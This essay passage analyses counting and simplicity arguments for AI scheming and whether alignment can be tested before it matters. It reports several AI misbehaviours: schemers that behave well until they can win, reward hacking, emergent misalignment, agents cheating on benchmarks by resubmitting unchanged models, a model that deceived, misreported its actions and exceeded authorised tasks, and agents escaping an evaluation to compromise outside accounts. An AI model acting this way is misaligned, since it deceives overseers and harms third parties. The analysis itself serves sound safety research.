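Among other objections, Belrose argued that Hubinger should not call his approach indifference, because weighting programs by length strongly favours short ones. Hubinger answered that the indifference applies to the bits, each of which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Both descriptions are accurate, and Belrose allowed that the disagreement could become one about words. Hubinger avoids the parody's false conclusion because he gives different functions very unequal weights.

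Her more important objection is that neural networks are not random programs. Gradient descent works very differently from the coin tosses, and she sees no reason to expect conclusions about one to hold for the other. She might agree that the program prior could lead to scheming, but she takes that as a reason not to model machine learning with it. She also said she knew of no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal talk of Christs, Luthers and Pascals.

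Hubinger's calculation partly meets the last complaint, since the arithmetic is valid if we accept its assumptions, and he claims little more for it. He says he would happily count over real weight settings if anyone understood them well enough. In the 7-input Boolean experiments, networks did prefer simple functions about as strongly as a program prior would, which gives some support to the overfitting half of his argument. But those experiments are weak evidence about the relative length of two goals inside a large language model.

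Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument: an overfitting network could compute something very simple on new inputs, such as a constant, so simplicity should favour overfitting. Carlsmith found this less convincing, and Hubinger's count shows why. A program that fits the training data and returns a constant everywhere else must still contain the training answers or a rule for them, plus a test for which case applies, so it is usually longer than the rule alone.

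### Search and long-term predictions

Two other alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt, thought the strict argument was weak but that there was a better one. Wentworth's version also starts from the reasons networks generalise. A network that has to solve many kinds of problem could store a separate method for each, or it could learn one general procedure for searching for solutions and give it a different target each time. The general procedure takes up less room, so the same bias towards compact solutions that prevents overfitting should favour it. Such a procedure has a place for a goal, which Belrose and Pope deny that networks have.

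The authors replied that they had heard this argument before and found it confused, and they asked for a rigorous definition of search. Wentworth answered that nobody has one yet, and that every science has had to start with informal concepts. If sound, his argument would weaken the case against goal slots, but it would not show that the goal in the slot is likely to be bad.

Greenblatt bases his count on what a network has to compute. To do well on long tasks, it must predict many distant outcomes, but it needs only one quantity that tracks reward almost perfectly. Suppose it tracks 1,000 distant outcomes and one close correlate of reward, and its motivation comes to depend on some mixture of these. A randomly chosen mixture will almost certainly depend mostly on distant outcomes, which would give the system long-term goals. But this conclusion again relies heavily on the choice being random.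 Training repeatedly strengthens whatever produces rewarded actions, so the correlate of reward may have a large advantage over each of the 1,000 distant outcomes.

### Many ways to perform well in training

The argument took a popular form in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its online resources, an AI would steer towards something other than what people trained it to because there are many ways to perform well in training. A reviewer of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that this proves too much. There are also many ways for an image classifier or a speech synthesiser to perform well in training, and people use both successfully. Language models also follow instructions in other languages after learning to do so from English examples.

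The reviewer also asked what counting adds once we give the possibilities unequal weights. A given lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter if the data make them improbable. Another commenter replied that probability always involves counting possibilities and multiplying by their weights, and that most goals would differ from human values under every reasonable weighting he could think of.

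The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes defended the argument by saying that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. There are many more programs of the form "the goal is *something*" than programs that name helpfulness as the goal. Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and the random bits that follow fill in the rest. This restates Hubinger's calculation in words, and neither version predicts overfitting.

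Byrnes also thinks that examples such as image classifiers are irrelevant to scheming. More training data can exclude a wrong rule for recognising cats, because the rule eventually gives a wrong answer. But more data of the same kind cannot exclude a wrong goal in a system that understands its situation and is able to scheme, because the system gives the right answers whatever its goal is. Byrnes accepts that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of danger. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver must track both the truth and its story, but thinks this evidence against scheming could be tiny.

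The reviewer had grudgingly given the post a score of +9 for its point about generalisation, but lowered it to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment. He said he should have stated his assumption that networks prefer quick computations as well as short descriptions, which would make a schemer less likely.

Gyges makes a broader attack in *Counting Arguments and AI*, comparing the case made by Yudkowsky and his colleagues to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance, ignoring that evolution proceeds by small steps from proteins that already work. Gyges thinks warnings about the vast space of possible minds contain the same error, because developers do not draw minds from that space at random. They start from existing systems, train on huge amounts of human text, and can study each system before building the next.

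This is a good objection to anyone who infers doom from the number of possible minds, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger or Byrnes, who consider only systems that have already done well in training. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because natural selection finds working proteins when organisms without them die. Training can select for good behaviour in the same way, but a schemer already behaves well in training, so this selection would not remove it.

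### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026 a forum post returned to the principle of indifference, using a puzzle that Belrose and Pope had mentioned only in a footnote. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

If we choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end, and the chord is then longer than a side only if its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners. If we instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is longer than a side whenever the point is in the inner half of the radius. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer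 is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

All three methods treat something as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. The post's author argues that it is likewise meaningless to ask about a "random" AI without describing the process that produces it. The choice of method changes the answer for chords by a factor of two at most, whereas changing $a-l$ from 10 to $-10$ in Hubinger's calculation changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

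A commenter answered that the choice might not matter for AI. The commenter argued that, of all possible settings of the weights in an enormous language model, a tiny fraction would be superintelligent, and only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly to people. To make friendly systems common, we would have to build a lot of very specific information into the weighting.

The author replied with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but a selection process gave clever animals legs fairly easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that reliably makes AI systems friendly. The author conceded that counting arguments should still provide some evidence, and to that extent disagreed with Belrose and Pope.

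### What behaviour can show about goals

Much of the dispute comes down to what people count and how they weight it:

| What people count | Weights | Overfitting | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit the data | Equal | Almost certain, which is false | Unclear, since functions don't come labelled with goals |
| Goals that lead to high reward | Equal | No prediction | Almost certain |
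| Programs | Halved for each extra bit | Unlikely if a short rule fits the data | Likely if $l<a$, unlikely if $l>a$ |
| Settings of the weights | Their share of weight space | Unlikely if a simple function fits the data | Unknown |

The lower two rows give better predictions about overfitting, but neither settles the question about scheming. The success of deep learning is good evidence against counting functions or goals equally, but we cannot infer the value of $a-l$ from it.

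They also disagree about whether good generalisation of behaviour is evidence about goals. Held-out data from the same source reveal when a network overfits. But if a schemer and an honest model would both get 95 per cent of held-out questions right, observing that score does not change the odds between them. Carlsmith makes a related point about the suggestion that SGD prefers models that behave the same way on training and test data. A schemer also does this, since it pursues its long-term goal throughout.

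Belrose and Pope would not accept that two models can behave so similarly and have such different goals, unless they would act differently in some situation. For a schemer, that is presumably a situation in which it believes it can succeed. As evidence that networks keep performing well when conditions change, they cite John Miller and colleagues, who they say found that training performance predicts performance even on fairly different test data. A commenter on the post noticed that the main graph in that work seems to compare performance on ordinary and shifted test data, rather than training performance. The result is still relevant, because it suggests that networks that do well on familiar inputs usually also do well on somewhat unfamiliar ones. But unlike an image classifier, which gains nothing by failing on unfamiliar photographs, a schemer would have a reason to behave differently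 once it was out of training.

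## What past training failures show about hard-to-test alignment claims

In 2024 a reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that Belrose and Pope had compared scheming with overfitting, a problem researchers had already solved. The reader argued that early attempts to train neural networks presumably went wrong in several ways, including overfitting, before researchers learned to avoid it, so its rarity today doesn't show that it was foolish to expect it then. Nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming, so the reader thought we should compare ourselves with researchers who didn't yet know how to prevent overfitting and ran into it several times before they solved it. The reader added that we may get only one chance with scheming, if Eliezer Yudkowsky is right.

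### Late successes and first attempts

Present success is weak evidence that a desirable property of AI systems comes easily, because people who can keep trying will probably succeed even if it is hard to get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt to produce the property succeeds with probability 0.8 if it comes easily and 0.1 if it is hard to get. The probability of at least one success is then $1-0.2^3\approx0.99$ after three attempts in the easy case and $1-0.9^{22}\approx0.9$ after 22 attempts in the hard case.

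To see how far an observation should move us, we divide its probability if the property comes easily by its probability if the property is hard to get, and multiply our starting odds by the result. Starting from even odds, these illustrative figures give:

| Observation | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Odds afterwards | Chance that it is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mature system succeeds | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 for easy | 52% |
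| The first attempt succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 to 1 for easy | 89% |
| The first attempt fails | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 1 for hard | 18% |

Someone who sees only mature systems learns almost nothing about how hard a property was to get. The order of failures and successes also matters. If the first two attempts failed and the third succeeded, the odds are still about 2.5 to 1 that the property is hard to get.

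### How the first networks generalised

The reader's inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the first attempts failed, and whether they did depends on what counts as failure.

Early networks often overfitted in the strict sense, and the exchange-rate network of Weigend and colleagues was useless without protection against overfitting. But the counting argument predicts that networks will do no better than guessing, which is much worse than a loss of accuracy. Morgan and Bourlard's largest network still scored 28 per cent after it had overfitted, when guessing would have scored about 6. Most early networks that fit their training data did far better than chance, and the failures that kept networks shallow for about twenty years were mainly failures of optimisation.

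The objection therefore supports a moderate expectation of overfitting, but not the counting argument. In 1990, it was right to expect that a large network trained on a small, noisy data set would need protection against overfitting. But even then, a network that fit its training data perfectly usually predicted new data better than chance.

### Taking the remedies away

Nobody can count every first attempt, but researchers can train a modern network without the known remedies and see how well it generalises. This tests the objection much more directly than the success of finished systems does. The ImageNet network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained without explicit regularisation lost accuracy but still did far better than guessing, and the small networks that Chiang and colleagues found without gradient descent also generalised. If good generalisation came mainly from weight decay,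 dropout or data augmentation, these networks should have done much worse.

Even a stripped-down network reflects earlier trial and error, because experimenters can remove only the remedies they recognise as remedies. People kept its architecture, starting weights and step size because they worked, and a different architecture or larger starting weights can make its predictions much worse. The data were selected too, since a collection of images on which every method failed would probably not have become a standard test.

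Suppose, again only for illustration, that a stripped-down network predicts well with probability 0.9 if generalisation comes easily and 0.3 if it depends on the remedies. Its success then favours the view that generalisation comes easily by 3 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than a mature system provides, but weaker than a real first attempt would provide.

We can ask the same question about alignment, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They describe most current alignment methods as ways of shaping the training data, such as fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour or using human preferences to guide it. Today's assistants behave well after developers have applied many remedies, so their behaviour is little evidence of what models would do without them.

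### Why overfitting was easy to find

Researchers could test for overfitting easily and safely, because a bad result on held-out data meant only that they had to do another run. The test also directly measured what they wanted to know, which was how well the model performed on data it hadn't been trained on. Tests of alignment have few of these advantages. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would pass, and its score would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

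Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can safely put a very capable AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as questions that test honesty, experiments on weaker models, or measurements of a model's internal signals, and someone then has to judge how much the results show about the real case. Bowkis and colleagues think that people are systematically bad at such judgements, and that capabilities research largely avoids them because a benchmark score usually measures what the researchers are after.

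Scientists have often corrected bad judgements by running more experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction is less reliable in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't safely rely on it at all, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed that their safety assessment was wrong.

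More tests help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned system 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss the system once in 3,125 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from an assumption that all five share, they all miss it about 10 per cent of the time, more than 300 times as often, even though each test is as accurate as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a particular problem when copies of one AI model do much of the research.

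A theory of why data may fail to exclude a bad solution comes from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who use Watanabe's singular learning theory. They compare two regions of weight space. One, around the setting $u$, contains a simple but misaligned solution. The other, around $v$, contains a more complex, aligned one. If we sample weights according to how well they fit $n$ examples, the log-odds of landing near $u$ instead of $v$ are roughly

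$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)}\approx n\,(\ell_v-\ell_u)+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose the misaligned solution goes wrong on 2 per cent of the examples and loses an extra 0.5 on each, so that its average loss is 0.01 higher, and suppose its learning coefficient is 40 lower. The log-odds are then $-0.01n+40\log n$. The misaligned solution is far more likely at 10,000 examples and far less likely at 100,000, and the change comes at about 43,000.

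If the two solutions give equally good answers on every training example, the first term disappears, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. The formula describes random sampling with large amounts of data, and gradient descent may not follow it. We also don't know whether misaligned solutions are the simpler ones. But the formula shows how a few examples that one solution answers better than the other can matter more than any number that both answer equally well.

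### The agent that ignored the coin

A video game experiment shows the same contrast. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Training on an endless variety of levels, the usual remedy for overfitting in CoinRun, taught the agent to handle new obstacles and enemies. But it didn't teach the agent to seek the coin, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

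Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its abilities in new conditions but used them for something else, whereas an agent whose abilities fail may get stuck or wander about. To make this distinction precise, they test which of two models better explains an agent's movements, one in which it pursues some goal or one in which it follows a fixed rule with no goal. In a simple grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

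Moving the coin in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. Many strange rules would have fitted the altered levels too, so this is further evidence that training does not select at random among the rules that fit.

The repair was harder in another game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of various sizes around that corner. The agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

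In a third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and needed a key for each one. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

The agent's estimates of future reward did not predict its actions. Training used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through that wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the actor kept moving right, away from the positions the critic valued most.

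None of this is overfitting, but once somebody had thought of moving the coin, the test was almost as easy to run as one on a held-out set, and a failure harmed nobody. The hard part was thinking of the right change. There are few changes to try in a game with one coin, but far more for a system that works in the open world, and some of those, such as giving the system real power over people, are too dangerous to try.

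### Bad behaviour that spreads

Language models can also generalise further than their developers intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can affect its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Unlike a jailbroken model, which has been prompted into complying with a request it should refuse, the fine-tuned model can still refuse openly harmful requests. Researchers have since produced the effect in three families of models by training them on narrow sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In some cases a very small change to the weights was enough.

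Emergent misalignment is close to the opposite of memorising. If a network had only stored the insecure programs it was fine-tuned on, its answers to questions about society should not have changed. The model instead learned something general from those programs. Testing it on held-out insecure code would not have shown this to be a fault, and people found it by asking the model about topics other than code.

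Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the path training takes. They varied the learning schedule for a narrow fine-tuning task to look for other solutions, but found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They could also partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. Both results suggest that bad behaviour spreads because of what the model had already learned, not by accident in a particular run, though the schedules were tested on only one task. If so, other cases may be predictable, but developers cannot rely on repeating a run to get a better result.

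In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking resembles over-optimising a learned reward, because the score keeps rising while the intended result does not improve. The spread to other behaviour is more like emergent misalignment.

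### Repairing ten known failures

Once people can measure a failure, they can often reduce it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training runs of about half an hour for a small open model, and saw how each version scored on three to five benchmarks.

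The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 53 per cent with an ordinary mean, but zero with a geometric one. They also hid another benchmark from the agents, and the leading method improved results on that one too for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to simulated conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke misbehaviour.

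When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This resembles overfitting at the level of the research process, and a hidden benchmark revealed it just as held-out data reveal an overfitted network. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, which is a deliberate version of choosing the best of many noisy results.

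The study also includes some first attempts by people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience of the relevant failures, who had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after a trial. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents, which could try repeatedly, passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, since the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But the difference in the number of attempts is what matters for the objection from history, because agents with a good measure and many attempts succeeded within hours, while experts with one attempt often failed.

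Chen and colleagues' approach depends on having a benchmark for the agents to improve, so they list failures that are new or too rare to have one as the first problem. They expect other failures to appear only during days of independent work, where each test takes far longer than half an hour. They also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

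A fix that works on one model may not carry over to the next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI said in late September it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard on both points.

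The model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Training may have improved one desired quality at the expense of another, but OpenAI has not yet established the cause, so nobody can say how closely the failure resembles overfitting. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations but does not name them. All three accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal report, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was.

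The tests did the job held-out data used to do by revealing a problem in time for the company to act. But success with the earlier model did not carry over to a more capable one, as we would expect if developers have to achieve good behaviour again in each generation. Even when a test catches some deception, its results don't show how much it missed.

### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers will stop being able to learn from failure when it matters most. In the central passage, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI system that is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After some point, it must never try, because it would succeed. On their account, engineers can test their methods only before that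 point, but the methods have to work the first time after it. In the illustrative figures above, this would be like judging a method by its success on the 22nd attempt, then staking everyone's lives on a first attempt at a different problem.

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize and have a commercial interest in the question, reply that there is no reason to expect a sharp line between before and after. They expect many systems to be able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They also compare AI development to a programme that uses genetic engineering to breed ever more intelligent people. The last generation might be able to defeat everyone else, but earlier generations would give plenty of warning. They think developers can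 likewise correct AI systems as they learn from each generation.

Their evidence is that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They say this did not require a general solution to alignment, because OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them. This is a good argument that repeated correction works on failures people can see. It gives little support to the idea that alignment comes easily on the first attempt, because the success came only after those patches. People who cite the good behaviour of current models have to specify which of these two claims they are making.

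Gradual deployment would help most if dangerous systems showed their faults early. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. They compare such systems to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners only once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that we can't learn much about AI from imaginary animals. But the analogy does identify the point in dispute, which is whether dangerous systems would wait until they could win. A system that planned to wait would have to judge correctly when that was. Suppose 20 successive systems all schemed, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of acting too early and getting caught. The chance of catching at least one would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. If the systems shared the same training and the same good judgement, their chances would not be independent, and the figure could be far lower.

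A failure can do damage even when it is caught. Digital Trends also describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Running the test led to this damage, a risk that did not exist when someone measured the error on held-out photographs. But OpenAI was able to investigate afterwards and could try again. The one-chance argument concerns systems whose failures would not allow a second attempt.

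### Whether anything could show the fear to be wrong

Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. If it predicts disaster only from superintelligent systems, and nothing about the weaker ones that come first, no evidence available today can count against it. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never appeared in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its motives. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could make any kindness look like a threat. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

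The charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested has some force, because a theory that both good and bad behaviour confirm makes no predictions. Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily present models could be made to act in a friendly way. Yudkowsky and Soares do list supporting observations, such as models that cheated on programming tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is recognisably human and therefore no sign of alien motives. But this does little to show that the systems are safe, since people can scheme too.

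The cookie example leaves out that we trust colleagues partly because we have a long record of people who could have poisoned an office and did not. Nobody has such a record for AI systems able to defeat human control. One commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weak ones proves little. The claim that such systems will be safe is just as hard to test in advance, so neither side can win by demanding evidence that does not yet exist.

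Both sides could still commit to predictions about the next generation of models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations to predict which new or rare failures the next one will show, given the current one's failures, abilities and training methods. A theory of alignment would earn some trust if it repeatedly beat these forecasts, and lose it if it repeatedly failed. However, the forecaster would learn only from failures that somebody had found, so its record could look excellent even if every generation also had faults that no test had revealed.
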